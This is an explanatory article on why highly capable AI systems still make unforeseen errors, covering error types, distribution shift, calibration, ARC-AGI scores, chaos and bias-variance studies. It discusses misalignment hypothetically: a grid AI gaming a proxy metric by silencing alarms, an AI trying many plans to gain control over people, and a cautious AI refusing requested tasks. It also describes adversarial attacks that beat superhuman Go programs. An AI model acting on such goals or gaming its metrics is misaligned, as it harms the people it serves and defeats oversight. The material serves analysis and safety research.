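# Unforeseen errors of highly capable AI and the limits of self-monitoring

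## What is an unforeseen error, and what does it take to correct one?

An unforeseen error is a mistake that a system neither expects beforehand nor recognises while making it. People make such errors too. A surveyor working from an out-of-date map, for example, can put a boundary in the wrong field, and reading the map more carefully will not help. In artificial intelligence (AI), the subject has become more important as developers give longer and more consequential tasks to systems that act with little supervision. Whether such a system corrects a mistake depends on whether it can detect the mistake and has any reason to correct it.

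The question grew out of debates about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at almost every intellectual task. Many accounts treat such a system as practically infallible, and the best-known worry about advanced AI shares that assumption. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) describes the worry as an AI pursuing, with superhuman competence, a goal its creators did not intend. In a January 2025 essay, a writer who posts as juggins objected to the assumption of infallibility on the grounds that a system cannot avoid a mistake if it does not know it is about to make one.

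### Whose standard?

The psychologist James Reason defined an error as a deviation from a standard. According to *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, this definition covers every case in which a planned series of mental or physical actions fails to achieve its intended outcome. It doesn't specify whose standard applies, and for an AI there are several possibilities.

A hypothetical AI runs a region's power grid. It forecasts demand, opens and closes the switches that route current, and tells power stations when to start. Its operators have told it to keep customer-minutes lost low, meaning the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes they go without. One evening, a fault forces it to choose between cutting off a valley of 200 homes for six hours, which would lose 72,000 customer-minutes, and cutting off a town of 20,000 homes for ten minutes, which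 would lose 200,000. It cuts off the valley because that loses fewer customer-minutes.

This is the right choice by the system's own objective. It may well be wrong by the operators' intention, because they picked the number as a convenient stand-in for reliable service and would never have left a valley dark for six hours to spare a town ten minutes. Even if the operators approve, it may be wrong by the interests of the people affected, since nobody in the valley had a part in choosing the number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also leaves open which standard to use. It defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Two people who disagree about whether an AI made a mistake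 may agree on every fact and differ only about which standard to apply.

### Four kinds of error

Errors of execution are the simplest. The grid AI correctly works out that it should take load off line 7, then sends the command to the switch on line 17. James Reason called such failures slips when attention fails and lapses when memory does, and kept the word "mistake" for a plan that was itself wrong. *What do family physicians consider an error?* recounts that the US Institute of Medicine later used "error" for both kinds, calling them errors of execution and errors of planning. In ordinary English, "mistake" also covers both.

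One way a plan can go wrong is through an error of fact, which rests on a false belief. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) In principle, an inspection report would correct the belief, and the AI's model of the grid already has a place for the correction.

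An error of concept is harder to repair because the system lacks the category it needs. Suppose tens of thousands of households have bought batteries that run the same software, which starts charging all of them at the same moment whenever the price falls. The AI treats households as many small, independent loads. It may have an accurate record of every household and still be unprepared for the evening when they behave as a single enormous load, because nothing in its model represents households acting together. More meter readings will not provide that concept by themselves.

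The valley is an error of objective. The AI carried out its plan as intended, with true beliefs and adequate categories, but the plan served the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the objective that developers write down is an imperfect proxy for what they want, as customer-minutes are for reliable service. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data and then wrongly applies it to new cases. A grid AI that had practised only in simulations where a secure supply and silent alarms always occurred together might have learned to keep the alarms silent, and would then count a broken sensor as success.

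### How learned behaviour goes wrong

These systems acquire their beliefs and goals through training. Developers of general-purpose AI first train a model to learn patterns from very large amounts of data. They then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for desirable outputs and penalised for undesirable ones. A power-grid AI might earn a reward for each simulated hour without an overload. This process strengthens whatever behaviour produced the reward, whether or not the developers intended it. During training, the signal that something went wrong comes from outside the model. Once the system is in use, there may be no such signal, and it must then find its own errors or leave them for someone else to find.

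Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bengio and colleagues say it improves accuracy on complex tasks and gives some indication of how a model reached its answer. Before throwing a switch, the grid AI might write that line 12 can carry 400 megawatts and that the switch would bring its load to 380, so the move is safe. Rereading those lines could reveal an error in the addition, but not that the figure of 400 dates from before a fire damaged the line.

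Training has a further limit, which is that it covers only some situations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now meets. With *x* for the inputs and *y* for the quantity to predict, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes it as

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y),$$

that is, inputs and outcomes no longer occur together with the same probabilities as before. Training tunes a model to make its average error small under the left-hand side. As *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) explains, nothing in that procedure makes the error small under the right-hand side, so performance may drop sharply.

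The inequality can hold for different reasons. The inputs may change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then used at night. The frequency of outcomes may change, as when faults on the grid become more common but each fault looks the same as before. The definition of a category may also change, as when engineers learn more about ageing cables and revise what counts as an overload.

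A shift is hardest to detect when the inputs look familiar. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the inputs can keep their old distribution while their relation to the outcome changes. The household batteries would cause this kind of shift, because demand would differ from last year's at the same price, hour and temperature. A check that compared today's inputs with past ones would find nothing unusual. The system can also cause a shift through its own actions, by steering the grid into states that were rare when human engineers ran it. A shift can lead to failure even if the system's objective is correct, but it doesn't always, because the features that changed may not matter to the task.

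### Known uncertainty and calibration

A capable system can anticipate many of its errors. The grid AI cannot predict exactly how hard the wind will blow tomorrow, but it can account for that uncertainty. It forecasts between 300 and 500 megawatts from the wind farms and keeps 200 in reserve, so a still day that yields 310 does no damage. This is known uncertainty. The AI assigned no uncertainty to the line that needed maintenance, so it kept nothing in reserve for it and requested no inspection.

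*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) draws the same contrast in a higher-stakes setting, a programme in which AI agents research how to keep their own successors aligned. The agents and the human researchers might fail to find a solution and know that they had failed, which would at least give people the chance to stop. Or they might produce work that looks compelling but contains critical errors nobody has spotted, and go ahead in false confidence.

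That paper is about systematic errors, which recur in the same form each time a system attempts a task. Statisticians call this bias. Incoherent errors vary from one attempt to the next, which statisticians call variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* associates bias-dominated failures with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and likens variance-dominated failures to industrial accidents. Running a task twice and comparing the answers can expose an incoherent error but not a systematic one, which comes out the same both times.

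Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, is part of how well a system estimates its own uncertainty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) states that claims a model holds with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If the grid AI assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 predictions that a line will hold, about 80 of those predictions should be right. If only 60 are, the AI is overconfident.

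However, according to *CALIBER* (2026), a model can look well calibrated by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which gives no clue to which answers are wrong. Suppose two grid AIs each make 1,000 switching decisions and get 900 right. The first states 90% confidence in every decision. The second states 99% for 800 decisions, of which 792 are right, and 54% for the other 200, of which 108 are right. Both get a perfect score of zero on the standard measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. But an engineer who rechecks the second AI's 200 doubtful decisions will find 92 of its 100 errors. If she rechecks 200 of the first AI's decisions, she can only choose them at random and should expect to find about 20 errors. The two AIs do differ on the Brier score, which averages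 the squared gap between stated confidence and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The first scores 0.09 and the second about 0.058, where lower is better.

Eight errors remain among the decisions in which the second AI was 99% confident. It could have predicted that there would be about eight, but not which decisions would be wrong. The accuracy of that prediction depends on the AI's past experience. After a distribution shift, the AI might be right only 70% of the time when it is 99% confident, and it would then be wrong about its own reliability as well as about the lines.

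### Two conditions for self-correction

A system monitors itself when it checks its own beliefs, reasoning and actions for mistakes. Calibration is one part of this self-monitoring. Psychologists who study it in humans call it metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) applies the term to AI, defining it as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. The paper's definitions describe what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, so the term need not imply that an AI is conscious of anything. The paper also lists metacognition among the abilities for which existing tests leave large gaps.

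Monitoring can work even when control fails. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) uses a two-level scheme from the psychologists Nelson and Narens, in which a lower level does the work and a higher level watches it (monitoring) and intervenes (control). The paper reports that models may have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions. For example, the grid AI might rate a forecast as unreliable and then switch the line as though the forecast were certain.

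To correct its own error, a system must detect it while there is still time to act. The system must also have a reason to avoid the error, which means the error must be bad by whatever standard guides the system's choices. A system can meet either of these conditions without meeting the other.

| | The system has a reason to avoid the error | The system has no reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| **It detects the error** | It can correct itself: it notices the worn line and sends the current another way. | It carries on knowingly: it leaves the valley dark because its objective favours doing so. |
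| **It does not detect the error** | It makes a mistake it would have avoided: it overloads the worn line and burns it out. | It does damage that it neither sees nor counts: its switching ruins motors in a neighbouring region. |

Each time the AI reroutes current, the voltage across the regional border dips for a moment, and over the months these dips wear out the refrigeration motors in the neighbouring region's cold stores. The AI gets no meter data on this damage, and no customer-minutes are lost. This is externalised harm, meaning damage that falls on others and does not count against the system's own objective.

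The errors in the table need different repairs. An inspection report would have saved the worn line, because the AI itself lost by burning it out and lacked only the knowledge. More information would not have helped the valley, because the AI already knew how many homes would lose power and for how long. To protect the motors, the AI needs both knowledge and a motive. If an engineer only installed a meter at the border, the AI would learn about the voltage dips and go on switching as before. Even a system in the top left cell, which has both the knowledge and the motive, may still fail to act on what it knows, as happens in monitoring without control.

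A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or accepts harms, that its developers or users did not intend. Definitions differ on where misalignment ends and honest error begins. For Shah and colleagues, an AI is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistaken if it causes such harm unknowingly. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias learned in training. By their test, the motors case is a mistake, and the valley case is misalignment provided the AI knows that the operators did not intend that outcome. Bengio and colleagues require only a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Under their definition, a grid AI that keeps ruining motors could count as misaligned even if it does not know that the motors exist.

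## Would a far more capable system still make mistakes?

A far more capable AI would make fewer mistakes on the tasks that present systems already attempt, but whether it would stop making them altogether depends on what other tasks it attempted. juggins argues that a superintelligence would still make mistakes because skill comes from acting, learning to act involves failure, there is always a harder task, and what a system learns on one task carries over imperfectly to the next. juggins also doubts that people could recognise these mistakes.

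### The four premises

The first premise rests on the difference between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. A person can memorise a sailing manual and still capsize on the first outing. juggins grants that books and schools reduce the number of failures a learner needs, but argues that people mostly produced the knowledge in the books by trying things and writing down what happened. No such record exists for something radically new.

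His example is an AI with superhuman mathematical ability that lacks the data to discover quantum mechanics. Suppose it has only the physical measurements available in 1800. It could derive every consequence of Newton's laws. It might even write down the mathematics of quantum theory, along with countless other consistent systems, but its data would give it no reason to choose that one as the physics of atoms. If it then designed a device that depended on how single atoms behave, the device would fail even though the design followed correctly from the AI's physics. More thinking would not reveal this conceptual error.

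The example supports juggins less if it is set later. By the late nineteenth century, physicists had recorded that hot hydrogen gives off light only at particular wavelengths, which they could not explain with the physics of the time. A superhuman mathematician with those records might have reached quantum theory decades before people did. Intelligence can substitute for new experiments when old data contain evidence for the answer. The more unused evidence of this kind today's data contain, the weaker the first premise becomes, but nobody knows how much there is.

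The second premise, that learning involves failure, is true of reinforcement learning, but the failures need not do any harm. A program can lose millions of practice games of Go against itself without harming anyone, because the rules on the computer are the real rules. A simulated power grid, however, may leave out parts of the real one. If its designers omitted the household batteries that all start charging at once in the evening, the grid AI will first fail in that way on the real grid. Some skills need almost no failure. For example, an engineer can calculate the load on a beam from well-tested theory. The premise therefore holds mainly where people have neither a reliable theory nor an accurate simulator.

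The claim that there is always a harder task is the safest of the four. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares three games in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Almost everyone learns to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room for greater skill. Chess leaves plenty, since the best programs have beaten the best people since 1997. In pinball, planning more than a few bounces ahead is impossible for anyone. A system that masters one game can always move to another, but a harder task does no damage until someone attempts it.

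Distribution shift gives the last premise general support, and the results on puzzles and Go below test it directly. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a system that keeps taking on new tasks will sometimes fail, not that it will fail without expecting to. A chemist trying a new synthesis, for example, knows it probably won't work the first time. The argument also needs the claim that a system's estimate of its own reliability may carry over to new tasks as badly as its skill does.

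### The incompetence gap

The incompetence gap consists of the tasks a system will attempt but cannot do reliably. Greater capability does not necessarily close this gap, because a more capable system may take on harder tasks. For example, a system that becomes reliable at running one region's power grid may be asked to run the whole country's.

People have ordinary reasons to deploy a system inside this gap. Suppose a grid company can hand its switching to an AI that saves £100,000 on a good day and loses £1 million on a bad one, and that 95 days in 100 are good. Over 100 days the company saves £9.5 million and loses £5 million, so it comes out £4.5 million ahead with a system that everyone agrees is unreliable. If it waits for a reliable one, it gives up that money and may lose customers to a rival that did not wait.

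juggins expects AI companies to behave in much this way, releasing products that are impressive and useful and that also get a lot wrong. He therefore rejects the story in which an AI passes from below human ability to near-omnipotence while doing nothing in between except quietly gaining capabilities. He also accepts a further point about what happens once the products are in use. Developers fix the failures they can see, because doing so makes the product more useful, and every year without a disaster makes people less cautious. The failures that remain are then the ones nobody anticipated. A fall in visible errors is what people would observe if errors were disappearing, but they would observe the same thing if only the visible errors were.

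### Errors on the ARC-AGI puzzles

The benchmark results available to juggins in January 2025 quickly became outdated. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, measures how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. In the early versions, the test-taker must infer a rule from a few before-and-after examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. A harder set followed in March 2025.

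The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation tests each game on ten members of the public and keeps it only if at least two finish every level on first sight. At launch the best AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an OpenAI model had reached 62.7% on the test's Standard harness.

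These percentages do not count games solved. If a typical good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human takes 10 scores 1%. ARC Prize also stops a run at five times the human's number of actions, so a level finished on the last permitted move scores 4%. Although a slow but successful player could get a low score, the foundation found that performance was closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before launch, the organisers had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI. That forecast failed within six months, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting that a particular weakness will last.

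The size of the improvement depends on the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and determines what the model can keep from earlier turns. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. A second harness preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. Sol completed all six levels after OpenAI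 changed two settings. Part of what looked like poor generalisation was loss of memory. The models still failed under the test conditions, though, and any system in use also depends on the software around it.

A higher score does not always mean broader ability either. The foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the code was not in the prompt. On the third version, a harness (extra software around the model) from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness gave the model a strategy for some games but not a general ability to learn new ones.

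Errors on any fixed set of puzzles have been disappearing quickly. Each new version of the ARC benchmark has exposed new failures, but its designers were looking for them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts how each one addresses limitations revealed by progress on the previous version. All three versions show that a determined search could still find failures, but they cannot measure how common mistakes are in ordinary work. The scores also do not show how many of the failures were unforeseen, since a model stuck on a puzzle may have clear signs that it is stuck.

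For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which are very different from games that most people can finish in minutes. If nobody can find another large family of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, that will be some evidence that errors disappear within the range of ordinary human ability. This would not refute juggins's third premise, which concerns tasks that are hard for the system, but the remaining errors would be in work that few people could check.

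### The limits that chaos sets on prediction

Some predictions lie beyond any system, however capable. In 1814 the mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and for which nothing in the future would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer him with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. If the initial error is $\delta_0$ and it grows at rate $\lambda$, then after time $t$ it is

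$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable limit $\Delta$, which happens at

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so cutting that error to a tenth extends the horizon by the same amount, $\ln(10)/\lambda$, however good the measurements already were.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses an idealised game in which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and separated by gaps *L* of 5 cm. If two balls start on parallel paths very close together, they strike the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the next disc, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. An initial error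 the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, by which point nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Taking 2 cm as the tolerable error, the formula gives the following limits.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring the ball's position ten times more precisely makes it possible to predict about 1.4 more bounces. Improving the precision from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a ten-million-fold gain, adds only about ten. Quantum mechanics limits any further gain, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Weather prediction has a similar limit. Heninger and Johnson report that beyond about 10 days, detailed simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the same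 place.

An AI that recognises the limit chaos places on prediction can treat whatever lies beyond it as known uncertainty and plan with historical statistics, so chaos alone does not cause unforeseen errors. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of system where the danger is greater: those whose statistics change unpredictably over time, and those that can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Past frequencies are a poor guide to such systems, so an AI that relied on them could be confidently wrong about the odds as well as the outcome.

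The LessWrong essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this kind of argument proves too much, because people also live among chaotic systems and still make plans that work. That is a good answer to the claim that chaos rules out superintelligence, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos limits how good some skills can get. The essay makes two further points that do narrow the argument. Nobody has shown that humans have found most of the world's regularities, so a superintelligence may have many left to discover. It may also control what it cannot predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright.

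Control lasts only as long as the controller keeps acting. AI Impacts notes that anyone steering the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew. If the sensors fail or the controller loses contact, the error starts growing again at the old rate.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

A far superhuman system would seem unlikely to blunder at Go, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and nothing depends on chance. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They rewarded the opponent for beating a copy of KataGo that did not change during training, whether or not the opponent played Go well. It could feed positions to KataGo's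 neural network and see the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights.

An adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to protect the ring and loses all of it at once. Human experts learned this method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

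Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 positions per move already make it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games. The extra search helped, but it left a weakness that a club player could exploit. One likely reason is that the network that misjudges rings also evaluates the positions the search reaches.

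KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this repair and two others worked. From December 2022, the developers had started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions containing rings. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. But a new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, by using a different trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones. Another adversary, which used a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

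Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which the defender learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the improved defender. The final defender beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% when the defender examined 512. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer to test whether the original design caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat that program too. They now suspect self-play, the practice of training a program against itself, because an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to exploit it.

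*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses the ring adversary to test how well a new kind of Go network takes in the whole board. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a way to find such weaknesses in game-playing agents with less computation and without training an adversary.

These results show that very high average skill does not rule out gross mistakes. They also fit the description of an error of concept, because Tseng and colleagues say the programs fail to represent a feature that human amateurs learn easily. The results are weaker evidence of how often such mistakes would occur without an opponent looking for them. KataGo beats top professionals in normal play, and an AI managing a power grid would face changes in wind that are not chosen to exploit its weaknesses. Go programs also cannot take advice in words. People can easily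 tell a novice how to defend against the ring, and a general-purpose AI might use the same advice, though only after someone had found the weakness.

### Could mistakes vanish at extreme capability?

One objection to juggins is that mistakes would almost disappear above some very high level of capability, because such a system would fit simulations to its data. A simulation can use the same few numbers many times. If three numbers describe how a gas molecule behaves, a simulation of a million identical molecules needs only those three, whereas a model that treated every molecule separately would have three million to estimate. A modest amount of data is enough to estimate so few numbers, and the simulation may still work in conditions that nobody has observed. The system could then fit a model that needs less computation to the simulation, and repeat this at larger scales, from atoms to molecules,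 cells, people and eventually the world.

This is a good account of why physics generalises so well, and it shows that imperfect generalisation need not be poor. But it assumes that the world has the same form as the simulation. The AI with the data of 1800 could estimate its three numbers perfectly and still be simulating the wrong kind of molecule.

Working upwards is also harder than it sounds, because each step replaces a detailed simulation with a simpler one, which is safe only if the details average out. AI Impacts doubts that they always do in the brain, where single neurons can behave chaotically and a forecast of their activity typically fails in less than a second. If a neuron amplifies disturbances smaller than itself, no simplified model of it will be accurate enough. The objection also has an exception, since a system cannot fully simulate a smarter AI without in effect building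 one.

Errors may become very rare where a system knows the right laws and the small details average out. These conditions hold in much of engineering, but it is much less clear that they hold for markets, politics or the behaviour of other AIs.

### Would the remaining mistakes matter?

An AI might still make mistakes without this affecting its power over people. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but errors at that level don't help a chimpanzee in a conflict with humans. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the point with the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win.

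An AI could also make up for unreliable plans by trying many. Suppose it has 100 independent plans for gaining control, each with a 5% chance of working, and needs only one to work. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, provided that failed plans do not expose or obstruct the others. The problems it would have to solve may also be far easier than the hardest ones it could attempt.

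Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a more hopeful argument. They hold that intelligence helps most with short-term goals and that rules of thumb replace prediction over longer periods, so people with narrow AI tools might compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely because chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence without eliminating it, and people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

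juggins accepts that a superintelligence would be able to overpower people. A botched plan might spare humanity early on, he says, but overpowering humanity would not remain difficult for such a system for long. What he fears is that it will do enormous damage by accident while attempting something harder. For accidents the arithmetic works the other way, because one failure is enough. If each of 100 independent experiments has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who hopes that an AI's mistakes will keep people safe. It does not touch juggins's conclusion, and it makes the remaining mistakes more worrying, since people might be unable to stop a system that was making one.

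### Could a wise system stay within its competence?

Expert pinball players keep the ball where its path is predictable. They catch it on a flipper and aim for a ramp that returns it to them, and they rarely try to predict the bounces between the discs. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that control usually works this way, and that only a fool gets into situations that demand genius. A superintelligence might likewise decline anything it could not do reliably, and it would then have no incompetence gap.

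juggins thinks something like this could happen. A system that recognised that some of its possible actions might destroy it, in ways it did not understand, could become risk-averse and reluctant to do what people asked. That would make it safer and also less useful, and its developers would have a commercial reason to train the reluctance away. People would want a superintelligence largely for tasks that nobody has done before, which are the tasks a cautious system would most often refuse.

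Caution also requires the system to know where its competence ends. The grid AI can tell that a wind forecast three weeks ahead is worthless, so it can avoid relying on one. KataGo had no comparable warning about rings. It chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning, so it would have defended if it had foreseen the capture. Avoiding anything unfamiliar would not have protected the grid AI from the household batteries either, because its inputs looked normal. This objection is partly right, since a wise system would avoid many of the errors that give some sign of danger beforehand, but it would have no reason to hold back from the others.

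## Do errors become rarer or different as models improve?

Newer models make fewer errors on tasks of a given difficulty, but the remaining errors are different in kind. On long or difficult tasks, a larger share of a model's error tends to vary from one attempt to the next, and a system can expose these errors by trying again.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the grid AI forecasts this evening's demand four times from the same data and gets 390, 410, 430 and 450 megawatts. Demand turns out to be 400. The average forecast is 420, so the AI has a bias of 20. The forecasts also scatter around their own average, and their mean squared distance from it, the variance, is 500. The mean squared error of the four forecasts is 900, which is the square of the bias plus the variance:

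$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} = 20^2 + 500 = 900.$$

*The Hot Mess of AI* defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} = \frac{500}{900} \approx 0.56.$$

Incoherence ranges from 0, where a model goes wrong in the same way on every attempt, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

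Statisticians usually estimate variance by training the same kind of model many times. The researchers instead kept each model fixed and asked it the same question repeatedly, which a system could also do to check itself. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced squared distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The Brier score gave qualitatively similar results.

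The study was done in summer 2025, so it covers none of the models released in 2026. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Test | What the model does | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The correct option |
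| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs 500 faults in real software | Code that passes the tests for that fault |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about, for example, its own disconnection | The option labelled as safe |

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they asked each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They also let the leading models assign probabilities to the options instead of guessing when uncertain.

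### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. But models generally reason longer about harder questions, so this might only show that errors on hard questions are less consistent.

Comparing answers to the same question helps separate length from difficulty. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as those with less, but much more incoherent. On the software repairs, attempts with more actions than the median showed the same pattern.

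This comparison still doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes inconsistency. A model that makes an early mistake may both write more and reach a different answer each time. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets models reason for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone were the cause, a bigger budget should have made the answers less consistent.

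A system might therefore take an unusually long chain of thought as a sign that another attempt would give a different answer. But length would be a weak guide to whether the answer was wrong, because accuracy hardly differed between the long and short answers. Backtracking was not a sign of more consistent answers either. The researchers measured it roughly, by counting how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. On GPQA the count had no clear relation to incoherence, and on MMLU incoherence was higher where the word was more frequent.

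### Larger models

Whether larger models made more consistent errors depended on the difficulty of the question. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every difficulty. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate at every difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

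*The Hot Mess of AI* also draws on a 2023 survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained each one's behaviour. The second group gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group judged more intelligent. This is weak evidence about errors, because a city council has more aims than a thermostat and will look less coherent on that definition even if it makes no mistakes.

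The most controlled experiment used very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions that curves 50 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. A standard optimisation procedure generated 20,000 paths towards the bottom, and each model learned to predict the next step from the current position. The researchers then started the models at 4,096 new points and ran each one for 2,048 steps using its own predictions.

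Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that these models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. In this experiment, though, the variance was between starting points. The models always chose the most probable next digit, so a second run from the same point would have made the same error. To notice such an error, a system would have to rerun the problem with slight changes. The grid AI, for instance, could rerun its plan with demand a few megawatts higher and check whether the plan changed disproportionately.

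### Industrial accidents or wrong goals?

*The Hot Mess of AI* presents its results as some evidence that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The accompanying blog post describes a hypothetical AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

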